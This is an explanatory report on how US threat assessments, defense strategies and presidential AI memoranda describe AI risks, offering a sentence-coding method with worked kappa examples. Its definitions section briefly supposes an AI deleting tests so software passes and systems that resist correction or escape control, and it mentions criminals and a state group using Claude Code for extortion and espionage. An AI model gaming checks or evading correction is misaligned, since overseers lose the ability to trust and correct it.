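# How US threat assessments and national security strategies describe risks from AI

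## The documents and what each is for

US officials set out dangers to the country, and their plans for dealing with them, in a small set of public documents written by the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the president's staff. Those that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) run from the intelligence agencies' threat report of February 2016 to a group of White House documents from the autumn of 2026. They variously describe AI as a weapon in the hands of a foreign government, a race that the United States must win, or valuable property that thieves want to copy. Occasionally they describe it as a danger that comes from American systems themselves.

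The documents vary partly because they serve different purposes. An intelligence analyst reporting to Congress has to describe the world, while a president writing to the cabinet can tell people what to do. A reader who compares the two without allowing for this will mistake many differences of genre for differences of opinion.

The relevant documents are the Annual Threat Assessment, the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy, and presidential memoranda, orders and plans.

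### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is the public report in which the US intelligence agencies jointly describe threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates these 18 agencies, known together as the intelligence community. The report was called the Worldwide Threat Assessment until 2019. The agencies produced it by custom until December 2020, when Congress required it by law in section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021.

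Section 617, headed "Annual reports on worldwide threats" in the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress an assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" by the first Monday in February each year. The director prepares it with the heads of the agencies and sends it to the intelligence and armed services committees of each chamber. If the committees ask, the director must also testify about it in public, and a closed hearing can follow for anything that would expose intelligence sources. Congress did not ask for recommendations or for an account of what the government is doing about the threats.

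The latest edition dates from March 2026. In it the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrates on the "most direct, serious threats" to the country, and mainly on those it expects within a year. AI has its own subsection there, next to quantum computing. The one-year horizon matters for a technology that changes this fast, because analysts could take a danger seriously, expect it in three years, and still have little reason to put it in. (The introduction does leave some room for near-term problems that might grow.)

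The agencies that write threat assessments are not asked to propose safeguards, so the lack of a proposal for testing AI models is not evidence that they think testing is unimportant. Legal limits on assessing American companies further narrow what they can cover.

### The National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy

The National Security Strategy (NSS) is the president's statement of the country's goals in the world and how it plans to achieve them. The National Security Council, the White House body for foreign and defense policy, typically compiles it for the president's signature, according to the Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*. The U.S. Code requires the president to send Congress a strategy every year, and a new president to send an additional one within 150 days of taking office. Each strategy must cover national goals, the intended uses of political,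 economic and military power, and whether the country has the capabilities to carry out the strategy.

Presidents have not kept closely to the timetable. Only three full strategies appeared between 2016 and late 2026. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, which put the 150-day deadline in June, but he released the strategy in December.

The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017) notes that national security strategies have tended to list broad priorities without ranking them or explaining how the government would achieve each one. A sentence about AI in an NSS is therefore good evidence of what a president wanted to present as important, but weak evidence that any particular agency has to act on it.

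The National Defense Strategy (NDS) applies the president's strategy to the armed forces, and by law it must support the latest NSS. The Secretary of Defense, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, issues it every four years. It goes to the heads of the military services, the regional and functional commanders, and the defense committees of Congress. It is tied more closely to spending than the NSS is, because the U.S. Code's section on the Secretary of Defense requires it to cover the size of the force and the major investments of the next five years. The current NDS came out on 23 January 2026 and was the first since 2022, as McBrien (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*.

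The defense statute requires the strategy to set out the most critical threats "posed by state or non-state actors". It adds only one danger that need not have an actor behind it, damage to the resilience of military bases, which covers things like extreme weather. China's military AI fits easily into this list, but a Pentagon system that fails by itself has no obvious place in it. The 2026 edition fits this pattern, since by McBrien's account its survey of the security environment covers the homeland and hemisphere, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and then the problem of several opponents acting at once.

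### Presidential memoranda, orders and plans

Presidents also write directly to their officials. An executive order requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The government numbers each order and publishes it in the Federal Register, its official gazette. A national security memorandum gives similar instructions to the security agencies, but a president can keep part or all of it secret. Presidents rename the memorandum series, so Joe Biden's memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 is NSM-25 and Trump's is NSPM-11. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates Trump's memorandum 5 June 2026.

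These texts follow no yearly schedule. A president writes one when there is something to order or when an earlier order requires it. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required NSM-25, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) differs from a strategy in that Trump addressed it to fifteen officials by title and eleven of its provisions carry deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

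Presidents seldom explain a danger at length in an order, so readers have to infer the concern from what agencies are told to do. In NSPM-11, Trump told the agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. This instruction is far more specific than the brief complaint in the opening about "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It makes sense only if someone in the White House thought that a supplier, quite possibly an American one, might switch a system off or change it without permission. The instruction doesn't show how likely they thought this was.

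The preamble deserves more caution than the tasks, because a public order is also an announcement. A Biden official said NSM-25 would be "speaking to many audiences at once", and CSIS lists four likely ones: federal agencies, American AI companies, allies, and adversaries. Only the agencies must obey it. Such memoranda affect companies indirectly, mostly through contracts. NSPM-11, for example, directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

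In January 2025, Trump used Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) to give three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) 180 days to develop an AI Action Plan. The plan appeared in July. Unlike an order, it only makes recommendations, which bind nobody until a further order or an agency decision adopts them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Trump and six AI companies signed, is even less binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It belongs with the presidential documents because of who sponsored it, but it is a promise by companies and orders no one to do anything.

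### Public texts and secret ones

All of these are public versions, and many have additional classified material. The law requires presidents to send Congress a classified NSS and makes an unclassified summary optional, although presidents have published their strategies since 1987. The Secretary of Defense must produce both a classified and an unclassified NDS. Biden kept part of NSM-25 classified. In NSPM-11, Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September 2026.

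Some material is unpublished. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most advanced AI models. Three months later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking Trump to release the framework.

An AI risk's absence from a public text is therefore uncertain evidence, especially in the NSS, since a president may leave almost anything out of the published version. The intelligence agencies have less discretion over the ATA. The U.S. Code requires them to submit it in unclassified form and allows a classified annex "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods". If they regarded some AI danger as a leading threat and could explain it from open information, it should appear in the public ATA. But the agencies also write many assessments that never become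 public, and the 2026 ATA offers policymakers more "in a classified setting".

### The documents by date

An order stays in force until a president revokes it, and a strategy guides policy until the next one replaces it. A threat assessment contains no directives, and it goes out of date when a newer edition is published.

| Date | Document | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
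| 2016–2019 | Worldwide Threat Assessment, four yearly editions | Describes | Out of date |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy (Trump) | Sets goals | Replaced |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy | Sets goals | Replaced |
| 2021–2025 | Annual Threat Assessment, five yearly editions | Describes | Out of date |
| October 2022 | National Security Strategy (Biden) and National Defense Strategy | Set goals | Replaced |
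| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25 | Gives orders | Rescinded 5 June 2026 |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Gives orders | In force |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommends | Current |
| December 2025 | National Security Strategy (Trump) | Sets goals | Current |
| 23 January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | Sets goals | Current |
| March 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | Describes | Latest edition |
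| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | Gives orders | In force |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Gives orders | In force |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Gives orders | In force |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Records company promises | Current, voluntary |

The gap in 2020 is real: the agencies published no assessment that year.

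Executive Order 14434 affects how to search these texts, because in it Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the change applies only from then on, so older documents keep their wording. The legal definition of AI stays the same for now, and the new name is not a measure of how capable a system is. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

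### Threats, hazards, misalignment and loss of control

A threat is a danger from someone who intends harm and can cause it. A hazard is a danger that can arise without an enemy, such as an accident, a malfunction, or a system acting against its operators' wishes.

If hackers working for a foreign government use an AI model to find a flaw in an electricity company's software and cut the power, that is a threat. It is a hazard if the company's own AI control system misreads a faulty sensor and cuts the power. The government can try deterrence, arrests and better defenses against the hackers. None of those would help with the control system, which needs testing before use and a person who can overrule it.

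Officials do not use this vocabulary strictly. The 2026 threat assessment includes extreme weather, but only as a cause of migration. NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" covers both "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". The choice of words can still have consequences, because presenting an issue as a security matter may make exceptional measures seem justified. Scholars call this securitization.

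Two hazards are particular to AI. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programmer might tell an AI system to make software pass its tests, and the system might delete the tests. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Either can happen without the other, though people often discuss them together. The system that deleted the tests is misaligned, but the programmer can still shut it down. A system with exactly the aims its developers intended could run on so many machines, or so fast, that nobody could stop it.

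Both count as hazards because no hostile person causes them. The label is a little awkward for a system that resists correction, because such a system starts to resemble an opponent even though it isn't a state, a criminal or a terrorist.

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt has both properties, and must prioritize research on them. The two terms are near-opposites of "loss of control" and "misalignment", which do not appear in the memorandum.

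## How to classify and count what a document says about AI, with the 2026 threat assessment as the example

Two people can read the same paragraph about AI and disagree on whether it warns about China or about machines that nobody can control. A more reliable method is to sort each sentence into a category under written rules and count the results. Linguists and social scientists call this coding, and the person who does it a coder. The AI subsection of the March 2026 threat assessment is convenient to practice on because it is only about a page long.

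### The seven categories

For each sentence, the coder first asks who or what causes the harm, then who owns the AI system. The order matters because foreign criminals sometimes use American AI tools. A coder who asked about ownership first would classify that use as a danger of American systems, even though the criminals cause the harm.

| Category | Who or what causes the harm | Whose AI system | Invented example |
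|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's tool | A foreign state, criminal or terrorist who uses AI | Anyone's | A hostile state uses AI to write malware for attacks on US banks. |
| Race | A rival that catches up or overtakes, without attacking | The rival's, compared with America's | A rival will have better models than American companies by 2030. |
| Guarded property | A thief or saboteur | American, as the target | Foreign spies are trying to copy an American company's best model. |
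| Own-system hazard | The system itself, through failure or behavior | Built or run by Americans | Navy software may mistake a fishing boat for a warship. |
| Domestic misuse | An American user or agency | Usually American | An agency could use AI to track lawful protesters. |
| Supplier risk | An American company that withdraws or alters its product | The company's, in government use | A contractor could switch off a model during a war. |
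| Descriptive | Nobody, or nobody the writer identifies | Anyone's or no one's | AI will speed up weapons design. |

The descriptive category takes in definitions, benefits, and any use of AI where the writer leaves out the user.

Sentences that could fit more than one category need a rule. A sentence about stealing an American model comes under guarded property, but one about attacking a hospital with the stolen model comes under adversary's tool. A failure of the Army's software comes under guarded property if a foreign hacker corrupted the software, because the hacker caused the failure, and under own-system hazard if nobody tampered with it. A criminal counts as an adversary unless the writer identifies the person as American.

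Each sentence gets one label. If the writer names two causes, the coder uses the one in the main clause, or the first one if both are in the same clause. The instruction in NSPM-11 that no "commercial entity or adversary" may disable a military AI system therefore counts as supplier risk. This rule is arbitrary, but two coders can apply it in the same way, which matters more here. The coder counts sentences in bullet points but not headings. The coder can look back within a paragraph to see what a phrase like "these applications" refers to, but shouldn't bring in a user or a motive from elsewhere in the document.

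To count as a hazard, a sentence has to describe something that a system might do or fail to do, not just use the word "risk".

### The fifteen sentences

The U.S. Intelligence Community devoted 15 sentences to AI in the subsection. They appear below in order and in paraphrase.

| | Gist of the sentence | Words | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a defining technology of the century | 23 | Descriptive |
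| 2 | Generative AI has drawn worldwide interest | 35 | Descriptive |
| 3 | Humans must keep control of the machines and of AI's use | 19 | Hazard |
| 4 | Leading in AI gives the US a first-mover advantage | 13 | Race |
| 5 | Other powers' progress challenges US advantages | 16 | Race |
| 6 | AI's impact on all industries will grow | 14 | Descriptive |
| 7 | AI has influenced targeting and decisions in recent conflicts | 28 | Descriptive |
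| 8 | AI could affect weapons design, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles | 25 | Descriptive |
| 9 | AI helps intelligence analysts with very large datasets | 25 | Descriptive |
| 10 | These uses carry risks, including that of AI autonomy, which need careful engineering | 23 | Hazard |
| 11 | Advanced chips make the largest models possible | 34 | Descriptive |
| 12 | Making such chips at home is a priority for the US, China and others | 40 | Race |
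| 13 | America's lead is driving other powers to build their own AI | 26 | Race |
| 14 | China is the strongest competitor and aims to lead by 2030 | 23 | Race |
| 15 | China is spreading AI at scale, at home and abroad | 25 | Race |

That makes six race sentences, two hazards and seven descriptive ones. The other four categories are empty.

Two of the race labels are debatable. A coder could reasonably call the sentence on domestic chip production descriptive, since the agencies list it as a priority for several countries. The last sentence, on China's spread of AI, doesn't compare China with the United States. It is labeled race because it directly follows China's aim of becoming the leader by 2030 and lists the means China is using. If both were relabeled as descriptive, the count would be four race sentences, two hazard sentences and nine descriptive ones, so race sentences would still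 outnumber hazard sentences, but by less.

No sentence describes AI as an adversary's tool, which is surprising in a report about threats to the country. In the closest one, the agencies write that AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations", but they don't say whose, and the phrase could equally describe American or Chinese operations.

Professional readers have supplied an adversary that the text leaves out. The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* (2026) says the agencies warn that adversaries are "weaponizing the technology". Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praised the technology section for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, and know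 this kind of document well. They may be right about what the agencies think, and readers of a threat report naturally assume a hostile user when none is named. But anyone who used such readings to compare several years of reports would partly be measuring the readers' assumptions.

The headlines about AI's rank also claim more than the assessment does. The Defense Post put AI at the top of the threat list, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) placed it among the top threats. But AI isn't on the agencies' own list of "top concerns" for the US homeland in the coming year, which consists of organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, major power competition, and weapons of mass destruction.

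### Whose machines?

The first of the two hazard sentences is in the subsection's opening paragraph, where the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". The second follows a list of military and intelligence uses. The agencies write that these uses are risky and need "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely.

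The agencies don't say whose machines they mean in either place. In the opening paragraph, "the machines" can only refer back to the "computers and machines" in the definition of AI two sentences earlier, so it could cover every AI system in the world. The later sentence is a little more specific and seems to be about American systems. It comes just after a list of uses (targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis), and the line about analysts making sense of immense datasets reads like a description of the agencies' own work. The sentence also advises careful engineering before deployment, and American intelligence agencies writing to Congress have little reason to give that advice to the Chinese army.

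So the agencies probably did mean to include American systems, but that is an inference, and the definition of an own-system hazard requires a system that Americans built or run. The result is most accurately recorded as two hazards with the owner unstated and none that the agencies explicitly attribute to an American system.

Both sentences are also odd for an intelligence report. Elsewhere in the report, the agencies judge that something will "probably" or "almost certainly" happen, and often give a case or a number. On people losing control of AI, they write only that someone ought to prevent it, and give no probability, date, example or account of how it might happen. The words "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly" don't appear anywhere in the AI subsection. The two sentences are therefore good evidence that the agencies considered the subject worth mentioning, but hardly any evidence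 of how likely they think the danger is.

### AI in the rest of the report

Outside the subsection, the agencies mention AI by name in only four sentences. In the foreword, they expect emerging technologies such as AI to affect national security significantly, which is descriptive. The introduction to the technology chapter places AI and quantum computing at the center of a "leadership competition", which counts as race. In the chapter on military threats, they write that drones, particularly in combination with commercial imagery and AI, will put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. That is also descriptive, because "many militaries" could include friendly ones. The overview of China describes its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, which fits best under race. These four bring the report's totals to eight race sentences,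 two hazard sentences and nine descriptive ones.

The last sentence of the technology chapter's introduction is also hard to classify. It warns that "these technologies", meaning AI and quantum computing, create "new risks" that need "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". The agencies don't explain what causes the risks or what a system might do, so the sentence is descriptive under the rules. But a coder who counted any unexplained risk as a hazard would find three hazards in the report instead of two.

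AI doesn't appear in the sections on cyber threats or weapons of mass destruction. The cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups (criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment). In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies list several technologies that could lead to new biological threats, including synthetic biology and genomic editing, and add that these could also cause an "unintentional release of pathogens", which is a hazard in the strict sense. Since the agencies included a hazard here, the format of an annual threat assessment can't alone explain why they wrote so little about accidents with AI.

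Defense One also pointed out that neither the report nor the Senate hearing meaningfully discussed AI in disinformation or election interference, which intelligence officials had talked about at length in 2024.

### The Director's testimony

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March 2026, the day of its release, and to the House committee the next day. Her account of AI differed from the report's. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate these threats in the cyber domain", meaning those from the four countries and the ransomware groups. She gave an example from August 2025, when "cyber actors used an AI tool" to steal data and extort money from government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions.

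Gabbard repeated the case to the House (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*), and it is also in the written statement (ODNI, 2026). Each of the three versions contains eight sentences about AI. Under the rules, two sentences in each version are about an adversary's tool, one is about the race, one is about a hazard and four are descriptive. The Director therefore told Congress about criminals using AI, but the report she was presenting did not mention it. The agencies used information up to 14 March for the report, so the case was not too recent to include. They gave no reason for leaving it out.

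In both hearings and in the written statement, the Director attributed the data extortion only to "cyber actors", without giving their nationality or linking them to a government. Defense One incorrectly reported that she had described "a China-run data-extortion operation".

The case is almost certainly one that the American AI company Anthropic had made public, since the month, the method and the types of victim all match. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) attributes it to a "sophisticated cybercriminal" who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organizations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The company didn't name a state. Its fuller account, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), includes a simulated version of the criminal's instructions to the tool, with a request to communicate in Russian. That doesn't establish a nationality,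 but it doesn't point to China. The same report covers a Chinese actor in a separate chapter.

The mistake most likely came from confusing this case with another. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spying that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. That group also used Claude Code, and tried to get into about thirty organizations. The mistake doesn't affect a count by the seven categories, because foreign criminals and foreign states both come under "adversary's tool". It would distort a count by country, especially since the testimony includes only one specific incident involving AI.

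The case also shows why the coder asks about the cause before the owner. The tool was American but its user was hostile, so the case counts as an adversary's tool. It isn't an own-system hazard, because Claude Code did what its user asked. It isn't supplier risk either, because that category covers a company withdrawing or altering something the government relies on. Cases of this kind have continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

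Gabbard went further than the report on the control of AI. She told both committees that humans must stay in charge of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests" of Americans. Unlike the report, she identified the victims as Americans, but she still didn't say who owns the machines. She described machines the way speakers at these hearings usually describe hostile governments. The threat still counts as a hazard under the rules because no hostile person causes the harm, but her sentence comes closer than any other in the report or the testimony to treating AI itself as an adversary.

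The three versions also differ on the AI race. The written statement and the House testimony include China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030, but Gabbard left it out of her Senate testimony. Only the written statement says that even if China "does completely overtake the U.S.", widespread use of AI "poses risks", which is a rare attempt to separate the danger of losing the race from the danger of the technology. Anyone coding testimony should therefore record which version they used.

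### Ways to get the count wrong

Searching for the word "AI" is the quickest method, but a poor one. The agencies use the word 17 times in the text of the subsection: eight times in descriptive sentences, seven in race sentences and twice in hazards. The total shows that they gave AI some attention, but not what they thought was dangerous about it. The search also misses the sentence on domestic chip production, the longest of the fifteen, and the military chapter's mention of "autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine, because neither uses the word "AI". A search that ignores capital letters wrongly finds "AI" in every mention of Taiwan and Ukraine. Searches of documents from after the September 2026 renaming also need to include "SI" and "Super Intelligence".

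Searching for "risk" also causes errors, because officials use the word for different things. In the foreword, the agencies write that competition over "supply chains and technological primacy", along with other pressures, creates "interconnected risks". The risk from competition over technology is mainly that of falling behind, so a coder who counted it as a hazard would mistake a description of competition for a warning about accidents.

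This method works worse on Gabbard's Senate testimony. The word "risk" or "risks" occurs in two of her eight sentences on AI. One is about adopting AI at scale and the other is about the battlefield, and both are descriptive because she doesn't say who or what would cause the harm. The search would wrongly count both as hazards and miss her one hazard sentence, which is about machines that might act against Americans and doesn't contain the word.

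Differences in length also make raw counts misleading. Hazard sentences make up nearly the same share of the report's AI subsection (2 of 15, or 13%) and the Senate testimony (1 of 8, or 12.5%), even though the testimony has half as many. Shares are unstable in texts this short, because moving one sentence in the subsection to another category changes each category's share by almost seven percentage points.

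Sentences also differ in length, so counting words is a useful check, though it changes little here. The sentence on chip production has 40 words, almost as many as the two hazard sentences together. Race sentences contain 39% of the subsection's 369 words, hazard sentences 11% and descriptive sentences 50%, compared with 40%, 13% and 47% when counting by sentence. If the two methods gave very different results, the coder would need to report both and find out which long sentences caused the difference.

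### Would a second coder agree?

The rules are of little use if another person can't apply them and get much the same result. The usual test is to have two people code the same text separately, from the same written rules, and compare their labels. They must not discuss the sentences first, or they may agree because of the conversation rather than the rules.

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of sentences that two annotators label the same way, can be very misleading when one category is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a search for passages about the renaming of genes, which made up about 200 of more than 19,000 words. Two people who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the words. Hazard sentences are uncommon in threat assessments, so the same problem arises.

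Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for agreement that would come about by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

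Suppose a second coder reads the AI subsection and finds the same two hazards as the first coder, but also counts the agencies' mention of the "autonomy of uncrewed vehicles" as a third.

| | Second coder: hazard | Second coder: not hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: hazard | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First coder: not hazard | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The two coders agree on 14 of the 15 sentences, or 0.933. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept to their own totals. Both would call a given sentence a hazard with probability 2/15 × 3/15, or about 0.027. Both would call it something else with probability 13/15 × 12/15, or about 0.693. The sum is 0.72, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.76.

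According to Artstein, computational linguists generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes accept values a little lower. A single disagreement therefore put the value here below the usual standard, even though the raw agreement was 93%. This is partly because the text is so short, and a proper test would use several documents.

Kappa also depends on which categories are included. If the coders calculate it for race, hazard and descriptive labels together, and still disagree only about the uncrewed vehicles, expected agreement falls to about 0.37 and kappa rises to 0.89. Publishing only the 0.89 would hide the fact that the hazard labels are the least reliable. Artstein therefore recommends checking reliability in finer detail.

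A stricter coder would lower kappa much more. Suppose this coder marks a sentence as an own-system hazard only if the agencies identify the system as American. Neither hazard sentence qualifies, so the strict coder marks none. The two coders still agree on 13 of 15 sentences, or 87%, but that is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. The remedy is to rewrite the rules and test them again. Here the new rule would be to label both sentences as hazards and record the system's owner in a separate column as American, foreign or unstated.

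Even a perfect kappa wouldn't prove that the labels are right, because two observers can share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Two coders who both assume that any cyber operation in a threat assessment is foreign would both put the sentence on "offensive and defensive cyber operations" under adversary's tool, even though the agencies didn't write that an adversary was using AI.

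## How the threat assessments' treatment of AI changed from 2016 to 2025

The intelligence agencies published an example of AI as a hazard in 2016. The 2025 threat assessment had seven sentences about foreign governments using AI and none about a system failing or escaping control. The 2026 assessment again covers AI as a hazard, in two sentences, but doesn't mention it as an adversary's tool.

Most editions have no separate section on AI, so a coder has to search the whole text for sentences that name AI or a kind of AI system, such as a large language model. The rules for sorting those sentences stay the same.

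### 2016: an accident that had already happened

James Clapper, President Obama's Director of National Intelligence, covered AI in the opening chapter of the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016). The chapter, "Cyber and Technology", placed AI between internet-connected devices and foreign data science. Clapper cautioned that the order of topics in the assessment did not necessarily show their importance.

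The AI passage is eight sentences long. One lists five consequences of using AI more widely: greater vulnerability to cyberattack, more difficulty working out who was responsible for something, better foreign weapons and intelligence systems, "the risk of accidents and related liability issues", and unemployment. In the next paragraph, Clapper writes that "false data and unanticipated algorithm behaviors" had already caused large swings in the stock market because traders relied on automated systems.

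The stock market sentence counts as a hazard under the rules because it doesn't describe an attack. Somebody could have planted the false data, but Clapper doesn't say so. The sentence is better evidence than either hazard sentence of 2026 because Clapper reported something that had happened. He doesn't say whose trading systems were involved, but they were presumably at least partly American, since he was reporting to Congress.

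The sentence that mentions accidents is harder to classify. Clapper names cyberattacks first, so the whole sentence goes in the "guarded property" category and the accidents aren't counted. Coding the list's five items separately would add a second hazard, and anyone publishing the 2016 numbers should mention this.

Four of the eight sentences in Clapper's passage on AI treat AI systems as targets that need protection. So does a ninth, later in the chapter, about how the use of AI in public utilities and health care would worsen the effects of tampering with data. Clapper was less worried about theft than about sabotage and deception. He wrote that relying on AI for decisions created new openings for "cyberattacks and influence operations", which means that AI systems could themselves be deceived. Later editions describe the use of AI to deceive people.

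The 2016 assessment has only one sentence on competition, which says that the United States led in AI research but that research by foreign states was growing. Clapper thought general AI, meaning systems with many of the abilities of the human mind, was "perhaps still decades away".

### 2017 to 2023: from topics to countries

Dan Coats, who became director of national intelligence under Trump in 2017, gave new technology its own chapter in the threat assessment. Erickson (2017) reproduces the outline in *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence*, where "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies" follows the cyber threat. Coats's opening statement that May, which summarized the assessment, does not mention AI. Printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Worldwide Threats* (2019), it covers North Korea, Syria, cyberattacks, terrorism and other subjects, including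 Russian interference in European elections.

The 2018 edition also treated emerging technologies as a key threat, according to Domestic Preparedness' *2018 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community* describes what is probably the same edition, in which Coats expected new technologies to disrupt labor markets and outpace regulation. He also expected adversaries to build weapons that strike "farther, faster, and harder". The prediction about weapons fits the adversary's tool category, and the one about labor markets is descriptive. However, both concern new technology in general, so neither should be counted as a sentence about AI.

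By January 2019 the agencies were writing about a "global race to develop artificial intelligence" (quoted in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment*, 2019). They expected the race to speed up development of highly capable systems for particular uses.

A larger change followed in the order of topics within the reports. Clapper had covered worldwide topics before regions, but by 2022 the agencies were starting with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *New Report on Threat Assessment*, a summary by Police and Security News, lists technology as one of eight transnational issues, after climate change and before organized crime. The 2023 edition also began with the four countries (CSIS, *The 2023 Edition of the Annual Threat Assessment*, 2023). Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, followed much the same order in her testimony, emphasizing the four countries along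 with issues such as climate change, terrorism and emerging technologies (*DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*, 2023).

### 2024: AI enters its "industrial age"

The U.S. Intelligence Community's February 2024 threat assessment mentions AI in 18 sentences across five parts. Eight are in a section called "Disruptive Technology", six in the China chapter, two in the foreword, one in the Russia chapter, and one in a section on digital authoritarianism and repression across borders. Eight of the 18 treat AI as an adversary's tool, four concern the AI race, six are descriptive, and none treats AI as a hazard.

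The agencies came closest to describing a hazard when they wrote that advances were moving AI "into its industrial age", with large economic effects for "both winners and followers" and possible "unintended consequences". Their examples of such consequences were deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video), misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

People normally make chemical weapons and computer viruses on purpose, so the agencies may have used "unintended" to mean that developers would not intend such uses, rather than that the uses would be accidental. The sentence counts as descriptive because the agencies named no user and described no misbehaving system.

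The mention of weapons in this sentence also seems to have had little effect on the rest of the report. The sections on chemical weapons, cyber threats and cybercrime don't mention AI. If specialists in those fields regarded AI as an important new danger, they did not say so in the public text.

US intelligence agencies were more specific when they named who was using AI. They reported that China's army was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems, and that China was improving its use of AI in intelligence work. Chinese companies already led the world in several mass surveillance technologies. Russia was making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts with them. The agencies also expected governments to use generative AI for "transnational repression", meaning the harassment of critics who live abroad.

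The agencies wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that companies and governments found it hard to "shape norms regarding civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". These could include American companies and the US government, though the agencies named neither.

The foreword's label is the most debatable. The foreword describes a competition between democratic and authoritarian governments that "exploits" AI and other technologies to gain influence over worldwide narratives. AI is labeled an adversary's tool here because the previous sentence describes China, Russia and others as fueling the competition with disinformation. A coder could reasonably label it a race instead, which would make the totals seven and five.

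### 2025: every AI sentence belongs to China or Russia

The 2025 threat assessment, published under Trump and his new director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, mentions AI in 14 sentences, nine in the China chapter and five in the Russia chapter. Seven of the sentences describe AI as an adversary's tool and seven describe it as a race, so none fall into the other categories.

The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" refers to the strategy's existence, not to its chances of success. The agencies also described a boom in Chinese generative AI and repeated word for word a sentence from the 2024 assessment about Chinese companies leading in voice recognition, image recognition and surveillance.

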